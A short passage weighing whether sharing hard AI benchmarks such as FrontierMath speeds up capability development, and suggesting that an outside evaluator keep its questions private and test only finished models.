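The concern is stronger for benchmarks than for maps of data centers, because a hard, reliable test helps developers design better models, while knowing the size of a competitor's data center doesn't. In the discussion of FrontierMath, one commenter argued that giving OpenAI the problems had given it a score to optimize and brought dangerous systems closer. Another thought that informing the world was worth speeding up AI development somewhat. A monitor can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping its questions private and testing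 only finished models, since a developer learns far less from one final score than from testing every experiment.
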